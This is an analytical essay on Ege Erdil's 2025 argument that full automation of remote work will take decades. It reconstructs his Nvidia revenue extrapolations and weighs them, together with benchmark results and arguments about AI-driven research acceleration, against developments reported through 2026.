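# Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade AI timelines and the founding of Mechanize

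## What did Erdil predict in April 2025, and how did he calculate it?

Ege Erdil is a researcher who forecasts the economic effects of artificial intelligence. Until the spring of 2025 he worked at Epoch AI, which tracks the computing power, data and money going into AI. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu helped run the organisation. In April 2025 they argued publicly that AI would probably need decades to do everything that people do at a computer for a living. Most people in the field expected it much sooner. The same month, they co-founded the company Mechanize to speed up the process.

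Erdil forecast when remote work would be fully automated, meaning that AI could do every task people do in computer-based jobs. An AI that writes nearly all of a company's software but cannot run the project does not meet this standard.

### The dates

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median forecast of about 20 years for full automation, meaning he thought it had an even chance of happening by then. He gave it about a 30 percent chance of happening within 10 years. That leaves about 20 percent for the second decade, so he considered the first decade likelier than the second. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate over AI forecasts takes place, gave a 65 to 70 percent chance for the same 10 years and said that in one important sense their views were not far apart.

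On the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Dwarkesh Patel asked when to expect a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that can replace a remote employee without anyone redesigning the job around it. Erdil answered "around 2045". Besiroglu said the date depends on whether the system must do most things or all of them, and Erdil confirmed that he meant all. Besiroglu then told listeners to move Erdil's prediction earlier by five years or 20 percent, which puts Besiroglu's own date at 2040 or 2041.

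The episode's title nonetheless places AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at all tasks) 30 years away. Neither guest had given that figure before Patel, just after hearing both dates, asked why full automation should take "another 30" years. Patel may have been thinking of an older estimate. In a written discussion in November 2023, Erdil's median estimate for the automation of remote work was about 40 years, and he appears to have lowered it to about 30 by March 2025.

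In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a March 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, Erdil debated Matthew Barnett, who held some of the shortest timelines at Epoch and would become the third founder of Mechanize. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years, or roughly 2060, for economic growth in the United States to exceed 5 percent a year for a couple of years running. Barnett said 10 to 15 years. The 2060 date is not Erdil's forecast for automating remote work. An economy can grow at 5 percent before AI does every remote job, or fail to for years afterwards, because growth also depends on factories, supply chains, physical labour and demand.

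### The revenue calculation

Erdil objected that people who predict short timelines extrapolate a trend nobody has specified. They see five years of quick progress, judge that little remains to be done, and conclude that AI will get there soon. But no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can take over. Labour's share of the US economy is one candidate for the trend, and extrapolating it gives a timeline of a century or longer. He thought people were really extrapolating how impressive the models seem, and nobody knows how impressive a model has to be before it can do most jobs.

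He preferred revenue, particularly that of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia is a public company and reports its accounts every quarter. Its sales also include spending beyond the AI labs, because large technology companies and other data center owners buy the same chips.

Erdil used the amount that the world pays people for remote work as the endpoint for his trend. Labour receives about 60 percent of US economic output, and the economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages. Erdil multiplied these shares by US output to get about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so he multiplied by four to get roughly $30 trillion. He then cut the figure to $20 trillion, a judgement he didn't support with a calculation, because most countries have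 fewer such jobs relative to their wage bill.

He then drew three curves from Nvidia's revenue to $20 trillion. He published the results without his calculations, so the arithmetic below is a reconstruction. It starts from $172 billion a year, which is four times the $43 billion that Nvidia had forecast for the quarter ending in April 2025, according to a company release that TechPowerUp republished.

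Growing from $172 billion to $20 trillion takes just under seven doublings, a 116-fold increase. If growth never slows, Erdil's answer of 7 to 8 years implies a doubling every 12 to 14 months.

The estimate is much longer if growth is linear. Erdil observed that Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter since early 2023, or $80 billion a year. At that pace, adding the remaining $19.8 trillion would take about 248 years. He considered this clearly too pessimistic, but he took the recent linear growth as a sign that the exponential trend would not continue.

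Erdil expected revenue to follow a curve between these two. Under linear growth, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. He assumed it would fall by about 30 percent instead, so each doubling takes 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next six take 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2, 5.9 and 8.5 years, and revenue reaches $20 trillion after about 25 years. The last two doublings take up most of that time, so the date depends heavily on the revenue target. If Erdil had kept $30 trillion as the target instead of $20 trillion, the date would be seven months later with constant doubling times and more than six years later with slowing growth.

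Erdil wrote that the 30 percent figure affects the date but not the broader conclusion, because any slowdown would give a multi-decade forecast. That looks wrong, because the same reconstruction gives under 10 years with a fall of 10 percent per doubling, and between 14 and 15 years with a fall of 20 percent. Reaching two decades takes a fall of about 26 percent, so the conclusion needs a fairly strong slowdown, close to the 30 percent he chose.

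Erdil cited the dotcom boom as evidence that such slowdowns occur. By his figures, the worldwide revenue of internet companies grew from under $1 billion a year in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, or ten doublings in ten years. It is still below $10 trillion today, and he counted at most two further doublings after inflation in the quarter-century since 2000. The growth rate fell suddenly, by a factor of roughly ten. His count of two doublings requires current revenue to be well below $10 trillion, because growth from $800 billion to $10 trillion would be 3.6 doublings before inflation.

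This is only one industry, and Erdil did not think AI would follow the same path indefinitely. He expected AI eventually to escape the limits that stopped the internet companies, because AI that does most kinds of work can help produce more chips, power and everything else AI needs. But he thought this feedback would start only after AI had automated much of the economy, which is too late to shorten the wait. He gave about a 10 percent chance to the main alternative, in which AI improves its own software and progress accelerates rapidly over the next decade. The dotcom case is therefore evidence only about the period before the feedback starts, and it shows that growth in that period can slow even after a decade of annual doubling.

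### What a chip seller's revenue can measure

Nvidia's revenue is an imperfect measure of a forecast about what AI can do, because it records what people buy, usually in advance. A cloud company that orders chips in 2026 is betting on demand in 2027 and after. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's latest filing, the largest cloud operators accounted for $60.1 billion of the quarter's $107.6 billion in data center sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, estimates that the leading AI laboratories will contribute about 15 percent of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). Much of Nvidia's revenue therefore reflects the expectations of a few rich buyers. It also reflects Nvidia's pricing power. The company keeps about 75 cents of each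 dollar of sales after production costs, and a strong competitor could shrink its revenue without reducing the number of chips in the world.

The finish line seems to me the weaker premise.

A chip seller may not collect all the wages previously paid for the work its chips take over. Customers and the companies that build the models will keep some of the value, and the work will cost less than $20 trillion if AI does it more cheaply than people. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point using the revenue of AI companies, which was then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. If those companies capture a tenth of the value of remote work, full automation corresponds to about $2 trillion in annual revenue, which the trend would reach in a little over four years. The commenter did not much trust the method and put the chance of the trend lasting that long at about 30 percent.

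The same change greatly shortens Erdil's own timeline. If the threshold for Nvidia is $2 trillion, constant doubling reaches it in three and a half years, and the curve that slows by 30 percent per doubling reaches it in six. Erdil expected so much spending on chips because he thought AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. But in that comparison he called $10 trillion a year of spending on computing generous, and that is half his threshold. Halving the threshold alone shortens the timeline on the slowing curve by about eight years.

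An error in the other direction is also possible, because revenue can become enormous without any transformation of work. Erdil made this point on the podcast, noting that people pay trillions of dollars for oil.

### Revenue per chip

Erdil also used revenue to estimate how productive AI was. In early 2025 the world had a few million H100 equivalents, a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and the AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, close to world economic output per person. He said this figure had stayed roughly flat since ChatGPT appeared, even though the models had improved enormously, and that all the growth in revenue had come from running more chips. He concluded that AI was not yet far more productive than an ordinary worker, and said he would not be surprised if revenue per H100 equivalent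 fell by 2030.

A LessWrong commenter objected that Erdil's $10,000 figure mostly reflects the price of chips. By Erdil's estimate of the brain's computing power, a chip comparable to a human brain rented for about $2 an hour, while an hour of human labour in the United States costs between $7 and $100. When companies compete to rent out chips and sell what the chips produce, revenue per chip settles near the rent, however much the output is worth to customers. At $2 an hour, a chip in constant use rents for about $17,500 a year, which is the same order of magnitude as Erdil's figure. The commenter also pointed out that the comparison between chips and human workers fails on some tasks. For example, a person typing suggestions into a programmer's code editor could not keep up with a model.

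The objection defeats the argument from the flat trend, because better models can leave revenue per chip unchanged while customers keep the gains. It is weaker against the argument from the figure's low level. If an hour of chip time in 2025 could have replaced an hour of work by a professional paid $50 an hour, across many jobs, buyers would have bid the rent well above $2 an hour until supply caught up. They had not, which is some evidence that AI could not yet replace such workers wholesale, though the rental price is more direct evidence of this than Erdil's ratio.

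Keeping the ratio flat has since become difficult. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, capacity grows nearly sixfold over the 18 months to October 2026. An industry that earned $20 billion a year in April 2025 would then need about $120 billion a year to earn as much per H100 equivalent as it did in April 2025.

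### Nvidia's sales since the forecast

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a 20 percent rise from the previous quarter. Those growth rates imply revenue of about $57 billion for the same quarter of 2025 and about $96 billion for the quarter to July 2026. The table compares these figures with the three reconstructed curves, in billions of dollars per quarter.

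| Quarter ending | Doubling every year | Growth slowing 30% per doubling | Linear growth | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 (company forecast) |
| October 2025 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 102 | 97 | 68 | 96 |
| October 2026 | 122 | 110 | 73 | 116 |

Nvidia's revenue has not grown linearly. The other two curves have barely separated after 18 months, and the latest quarter falls about halfway between them, so the level of revenue is not yet enough to distinguish a forecast of 7 years from one of 25. The growth rate is a bigger problem for Erdil, whose argument required growth to slow as revenue doubled. Revenue grew at an annual pace of roughly 75 percent from April to October 2025, and by 103 percent over the following year.

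A slowdown that begins later also causes a much shorter delay. Under Erdil's 30 percent rule, revenue reaches $20 trillion around 2050 if the rule applies from April 2025, and about 2041 if it applies from October 2026, with a first doubling of one year in both cases.

The slowdown may now be starting. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter, but secwatch.observer notes that the quarter includes an extra week, which accounts for most of the increase. EconoTimes reports that Kress forecasts growth of about 75 percent for the next fiscal year. A drop from 103 to 75 percent over slightly less than one doubling would be close to the rate of decline Erdil assumed.

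Besiroglu gave a different revenue test on the podcast. He thought OpenAI had perhaps a 40 percent chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, without saying by when, and said that reaching it would not change his mind much. He said $500 billion would change his mind "quite a lot". Nvidia's sales now run at $463 billion a year, but they don't count toward this test because it covers what customers pay for AI, not what AI companies and their suppliers pay for chips.

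Neither Erdil nor Besiroglu appears to have published a revised date in 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, a comparison of forecasts up to April 2026, places both men later than everyone else it plots. It uses a looser milestone, though, which is AI that can do *most* purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It names Besiroglu as an exception to the general shift to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. Every forecaster in the comparison who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

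## Why did he think benchmark scores overstated how close AI was to doing whole jobs?

By April 2025 AI models could solve contest programming problems and university mathematics questions that most people cannot. But different tasks are hard for machines and for people, so Erdil and Besiroglu rejected many forecasters' conclusion that AI would soon do the jobs of people with those skills.

### Moravec's paradox

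Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. In the interview with Patel, Erdil's most extreme example was multiplying 100-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do mentally but which was among the first things computers could do. Yet he could not ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to pick up a cup.

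Besiroglu gave an evolutionary reason. People acquired advanced language perhaps 100,000 years ago and invented chess far more recently. Natural selection has had little time to improve either skill, and the pressure was weak because such skills did little for survival when they first appeared. Sight and movement are hundreds of millions of years older, so humans are far better at them. Matching human performance is therefore much harder for a robot reaching for a cup than for a chess program.

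People who do well at programming contest problems also tend to be good engineers, so companies often hire junior programmers based on their contest performance. Besiroglu said this link is weaker in AI. He thought OpenAI's o3-mini was perhaps the best model at contest problems, but not the best at helping people write software. A contest score is poor evidence of how well a model would do the job, because the model may lack ordinary abilities that people bring to it.

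Patel used the paradox to argue against them, saying that long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it must have evolved recently and AI should pick it up quickly. Erdil answered that animals already pursue long-term goals. In his view, humans pulled ahead because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from. He thought an AI with the abilities animals have might already amount to AGI.

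The exchange shows that the paradox alone predicts little, because someone first has to decide how old a skill is, and most office work mixes old and new skills.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *You Better Mechanize* (2025) that people use the same brain for chess and for walking, so the difference between the two skills must come from better algorithms, not more computing power. If so, better software could close the gap without decades of chip building. But evolution took a very long time to find those algorithms, and AI researchers may not find them quickly either.

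### Tidy tasks and whole jobs

Patel's main evidence for rapid progress came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Time horizons had been doubling every seven months, and Patel suggested that by 2030 AI might do tasks that take a person a month or a year.

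Erdil objected that METR could include only compact, closed tasks with a clear measure of success. In one, the AI must repair a working model after someone has scrambled part of it. A person who could do this would probably make a good researcher, but real research rarely consists of such problems. METR largely agrees. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work and notes that AI agents did worse on messier ones. It adds that METR's timings probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people METR hires lack the background on each task that an employee would have.

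Erdil also thought people misjudge what jobs consist of. Booking flights, for example, takes up only a small part of a travel agent's time. Patel replied that everything else people do on a computer is made up of similar steps. Erdil answered that everything people do is likewise made up of body movements, and the difficulty is in combining them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has since given a reason why putting the steps together may be easier than Erdil supposed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she points out that long projects split into parts more easily than short ones do. Teams routinely share a year of software development, but they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work for others. Cotra doubts this will fully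 work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

### Counting the missing abilities

Besiroglu estimated how far AI had to go by counting major abilities. Over about ten years, the computing power used for the largest models had risen tenfold nine or ten times. In that time AI had learned to play complex games, use language, and reason, which he grouped with coding and mathematics. AI had therefore gained about one major ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold rise in computing power. He suggested that AI might still be unable to stay coherent over very long tasks, act independently, or fully understand images and sound as well as text. He thought three or four more tenfold rises were possible before AI took a sizeable share of world output.

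The two rates give very different dates. If one ability arrives every three years, the three missing ones would arrive by 2034. If each ability takes a thousandfold rise in computing power, all three would need nine tenfold rises, but only three or four remain, enough for one ability. The case for decades therefore requires new abilities to depend on computing power and not simply on time. It also depends on how Besiroglu drew up the list, since counting coding and reasoning separately gives a faster rate from the same history.

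Patel replied that the latest abilities had taken little additional computing. He estimated that turning a text predictor into ChatGPT had taken about 1 percent more, and said that reasoning had also taken only a small share. Using a computer independently, he suggested, might take just as little. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looked easy only in hindsight. In 2015 it would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training text and faster ways to run the models. Patel said that researchers in 2015 had nothing to build on, whereas now they had language models. Erdil was not convinced that these were the right foundation. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had also looked like the right foundation, but researchers who tried to extend its approach to mathematics had little success.

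Patel has turned out to be closer to the truth about independent action. 80,000 Hours says Claude Opus 4.5 made AI agents reliable enough for substantial programming projects in late 2025, about eight months after the podcast. It attributes the change to more data and computing power, with no visible progress on the architectural advances that sceptics had thought necessary.

That also supports Mowshowitz's best objection, that AI's ability at one part of a job may be highly correlated with its ability at the others. If a better model improves at many parts at once, counting missing abilities one by one overstates the wait. Mowshowitz added that AI does not need every ability to displace workers. If it does 90 percent of a job, one person can do the remaining work of ten, and the other nine may lose their jobs. This doesn't change Erdil's date, which is for every task, but much of the economic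 effect could come years earlier.

### The comparison with human brains

Erdil expected AI to lose most of its advantage in speed and cost as it took on harder work. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent does. This is why he thought AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced.

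Erdil then estimated when that much would exist. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ operations a year, or about 10²⁶ per second. He put the human brain at 10¹⁵ operations per second, so eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁴ per second. The chips would have about 12 times the computing power of all human brains combined.

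Only the number of people is well known. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to match a brain, or whether AI software will be more or less efficient than the brain's. The $10 trillion is also a guess. The price trend has to last two decades, and it recently reversed, at least for renters. 80,000 Hours reports that the rent for an H100 chip rose 50 percent between December 2025 and July 2026.

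He also counted too many brains, because his total includes everyone, even farmers and children, while his argument is only about people who do remote work. If one person in ten does remote work, AI needs a tenth as much computing power.

The effect of a tenfold error on the date depends on how fast computing power grows. Erdil put the total for Nvidia's data center chips at 4 × 10²¹ operations per second in late 2024. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, that total must rise tenfold about every four and a half years. At that rate, chips match all human brains around 2040, and a tenfold error moves the date by between four and five years. If capacity instead keeps doubling every seven months, as Epoch AI has found, chips match all human brains in 2031, and a tenfold error moves the date by about two years. Across both growth rates, a tenfold error in either direction gives dates from 2029 to 2045. Erdil's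 forecast is at the late end of that range, so the comparison gives it little independent support.

### How the named tests turned out

Some of the tests Erdil and Besiroglu named were forecasts, and others described what AI could do in April 2025. Later progress can show that the abilities AI lacked then were closer than they thought, even if their descriptions were accurate at the time.

Erdil's one dated forecast was that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. This came true, and AI may already have been able to do it when he made the forecast, since Mowshowitz reported seeing OpenAI's Operator agent book flights that April. By mid-2026 AI was doing much harder errands. According to 80,000 Hours, an AI system running a café in Stockholm had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband.

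Erdil thought AI was "very far" from being able to play an arbitrary new game from the online games store Steam. Besiroglu said it would substantially change his view if AI finished a game released after its training that nobody had discussed online. No result quite meets this standard, but AI has come much closer. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. But the internet is full of advice about that game, so it tests only part of what Besiroglu had in mind.

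Erdil's Pokémon example described AI as it was at the time. Claude had spent 48 hours stuck in Mount Moon, a cave in *Pokémon Red*, although it could probably have told a player how to get out. Erdil used this to show that a model can have information and still not act on it. AI systems still have this problem. The one at the Stockholm café, for example, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that had no way to cook them.

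Erdil's remark about mathematics soon became outdated. He said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, or notice a useful resemblance between two fields. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. 80,000 Hours reports that the proof used a technique from a very different branch of mathematics, the kind of connection Erdil had not seen models make. The model was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics, and it worked without mathematical software.

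A proof need not contain a new concept, so this result does not fully answer Erdil's question. But Moravec's paradox gave him good reason to expect such results. Mathematics is a recent human invention, and computers can check much of it automatically. For the same reasons, AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

Erdil also predicted that AI would become slower and more expensive as people gave it longer and more varied tasks. He was talking about new and harder tasks, so the rapid fall in the cost of getting AI to do any given task does not refute him. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is a better test. According to 80,000 Hours, Redwood found that as METR's tasks got longer, the cost of completing them with AI stayed at around 3 percent of the cost of hiring a person.

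Total spending on AI has grown. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. But Erdil's argument required AI to become more expensive relative to people, which has not happened on software tasks. His figure for speed, less than ten times faster than people, has held up better. It fits METR's finding that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

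### Whether messy work is catching up

AI has improved at messy work since April 2025, but it has probably improved faster on tidy tests. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which came out the week of the podcast. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2027 and a year in mid-2028, ahead of Patel's date of 2030.

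The pace of this trend is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a plausible error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 40 hours, or one working week, could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but get steadily harder beyond that, so recent models did not have the easiest part of the scale.

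Results from real work are much lower. Udinmwen reports that, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at checking on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. An AI that succeeds about half the time on real research tasks lasting a few hours, and equally often on METR tasks lasting a week, is completing METR tasks at least ten times as long as the real ones.

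Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a larger gap. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's gap widened between June and October 2026. The benchmark figures are extrapolations from a broader index, not METR's own measurements. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the real-work horizons too short.

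Other tests show a similar split. 80,000 Hours reports the first three results in the table.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: well-specified tasks from 44 professions | AI beat experts about 40% of the time (September 2025) | Graders preferred the expert under 5% of the time (mid-2026) |
| Vending-Bench 2: running a simulated vending machine | About $1,000 at the end (mid-2025) | About $10,000, against an estimated $60,000 or more for a good human player (mid-2026) |
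| AA-Briefcase: a month of office work | None | The best model completed everything in about 3% of tasks (mid-2026) |
| Remote freelance projects | None | AI failed at more than 95% (April 2026) |

AI models did the later grading for GDPval, and human graders might have been less generous. The freelance figure, from MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), is eight months old, so it may understate what AI can do today.

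Epoch AI, where Erdil used to work, has tried to automate its own jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier trial by Epoch's Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

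METR has also begun to test judgement by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below" for models a year ago.

No test yet measures progress on tidy and messy work on the same scale, so it is hard to predict how long the gap will last. It could close quickly. MIT FutureTech cites evidence from METR that models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years.

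## Could AI that automates its own research bring the date forward?

Many people who expect full automation within a few years think AI will learn to do AI research first, and that progress will then speed up sharply. The strongest version of this idea is the software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Erdil's 20-year median depends on this being unlikely, because he saw little else that could speed up progress before AI had automated much of the economy.

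### The feedback loop

AI was already good at programming in 2025, and proponents expect it to master AI research well before it can do every other remote job. An AI company could then run thousands of copies of its best model as researchers. Some of their discoveries would reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips could run more copies. Others would make each copy more capable. With more copies and better ones, the company would find the next improvements sooner.

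Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Patel argued on the podcast that better software helps here, because more efficient training lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Besiroglu estimated that GPT-4o cost perhaps a hundredth as much to run as the original GPT-4 for the same ability. Patel added that much AI research consists of small improvements, such as faster low-level code or new simulated tasks for training, which many AI researchers could work on in parallel.

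### Erdil's objections

Erdil doubted that AI could do a researcher's job much sooner than remote work in general, because real research involves many messy details besides writing code and interpreting experiments. If AI can do all of it only when it can do nearly everything else, it will start automating its own research too late to change the date. A LessWrong commenter largely agreed about the difficulty, but expected companies to automate AI research first because they have the strongest motive to do so and the most data and expertise.

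Erdil also thought that experimental compute and data would limit progress however many AI researchers a lab had. Economists call such inputs complementary, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the others. Suppose an advance takes a month, and researchers spend half of it thinking and writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the advance still takes 55 percent of a month, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking and coding would only double the pace. Faster experiments would raise that limit. If AI speeds up the thinking and coding tenfold and better software halves the time experiments take, the advance takes 30 percent of a month and research goes 3.3 times as fast.

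But labs cannot shrink their experiments much if the important results appear only in large ones. Erdil wrote that most important software innovations seem to work only at large scale, so software progress might slow once a lab stopped adding chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this some support, suggesting that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. It also suggests that most software progress may come from better training data, which leaves open how much of that data AI could produce for itself.

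Erdil called his arguments "not very strong". If they failed, he thought there was about a 50 percent chance of a software-only singularity. His 10 percent estimate was the chance that, within ten years, software progress in AI becomes ten times as fast, while the stock of computing power no more than doubles, for at least a few consecutive months. Together the two figures imply about an 80 percent chance that his arguments hold. That is high for arguments he considered weak, though any one of them might be enough to prevent the singularity.

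His estimate was not unusual. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports forecasts of a smaller speedup over a shorter period, a tripling by 2029 in the growth of computing power adjusted for better software. The median expert gave it a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) gave it 8 percent.

### Growth through the wider economy

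Erdil expected explosive growth eventually. He thought it would come from a loop in which broad automation pays for more chips and power, but that this loop would start too late to bring his date forward. The loop expands computing power and real-world data along with research effort, so it avoids the shortages he expected to stop a software-only singularity.

Besiroglu said that calling this an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

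Patel asked why growth had to be so broad, when AI might build a cluster of robot factories in the desert while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because the factories would produce hardware.

AI companies already run a smaller version of the loop by spending their revenue on chips, which help them build better models and earn more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. On Erdil's account, such a loop could do little to speed up AI progress before broad automation.

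### How much does research depend on chips?

Besiroglu cited the history of computing as evidence that software progress depends heavily on computing power. Traditional software improved by about 30 percent a year, roughly in line with hardware. AI software did the same until the rise of deep learning, when progress in both software and computing power sped up. Major innovations also tend to come from labs with many chips, not from universities. Several of these innovations were ways to use chips better. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which lets a model do more of its calculations in parallel.

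Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less computing power. Erdil replied that complementarity also means a badly run lab can waste its chips. This explains OpenAI's success, but it does not answer Patel's first objection to the historical evidence. Money and talented researchers go to the same labs as chips, so the clustering of innovation cannot show which of the three matters most.

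Besiroglu acknowledged that the data were poor. He said that even assuming experiments don't matter, estimates of the returns to research effort leave it unclear whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or only sustain steady exponential growth. A direct test would require increasing one input enormously while holding the other fixed, which labs rarely do.

Patel's best counter-evidence was a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much they would achieve with a thirtieth of their computing power. Patel first said they expected to make a third of their usual progress, then restated the result with different numbers, so the figures are rough.

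The survey matters because an AI that works 30 times as fast as a person on the same chips has a thirtieth of the computing power for each day's worth of work. If it makes a third of the usual progress per day's worth of work but does 30 days' worth in a day, research goes ten times as fast, which is the speedup in Erdil's 10 percent estimate. If research is instead half thinking and half waiting, as in the earlier example, thinking 30 times as fast makes research only 1.9 times as fast.

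Erdil answered that an individual researcher with fewer chips can still borrow ideas from colleagues who have more. Nobody knows what would happen if a whole company or industry lost most of its computing power.

Patel also described a highly paid AI researcher who said AI saved 24 to 36 hours a week on unfamiliar work. Erdil distrusted such claims, and evidence from METR supports his doubts. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* describes a trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI, although they thought it made them faster.

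### Replies on LessWrong

One commenter thought Erdil had neglected AI that is much smarter and faster than people. The commenter imagined a civilisation where the smartest person was only as able as today's median person and every brain ran 50 times slower. Technology would surely advance much more slowly there, the commenter argued, so a large workforce of AI researchers far smarter and 50 times faster than people should greatly speed up progress. Another commenter doubted that Erdil denied this, and suggested that Erdil might not expect AI to be much faster or smarter than people when it first automates remote work.

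Companies could already pay more to run a model at ten times the usual speed. If speed is very valuable, they would buy it first for AI research and a few other key sectors, long before AI could do everyone's job. This is a good objection to treating automation as one broad advance, but it assumes those sectors can make good use of extra speed without more of their other inputs, which is the point in dispute.

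The commenters also challenged complementarity. If slowing researchers down would greatly delay progress but speeding them up would barely help, the field must be close to the point where labour stops being the limit. One commenter asked why anyone should expect such a coincidence.

However, companies choose how much to spend on researchers and on chips, and they have good reason to keep the two in balance. If an advance takes a month split evenly between thinking and experiments, thinking ten times slower makes it take five and a half months, while thinking ten times faster saves less than half a month. The asymmetry therefore need not be a coincidence, because a balanced budget can produce it. How strong the asymmetry is in real AI research is unknown.

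The commenter who gave full automation within ten years a 65 to 70 percent chance suspected that their more important disagreement with Erdil was about the near term. The commenter gave AGI within three years a 25 to 30 percent chance, partly because growth in computing power and research effort would probably slow around 2029.

### Faster research at Anthropic

In the first half of 2026 there was little sign that AI was greatly speeding up AI research. Anthropic's Mythos model brought a sudden jump in ability that spring, but Anthropic said human researchers made the advances without significant help from AI. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes that statement and names larger training runs as another likely cause. In July, METR (2026) cited Anthropic's estimate that the overall speedup to its research was well short of twofold. METR guessed that the overall pace would double once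 AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which could happen within about a year.

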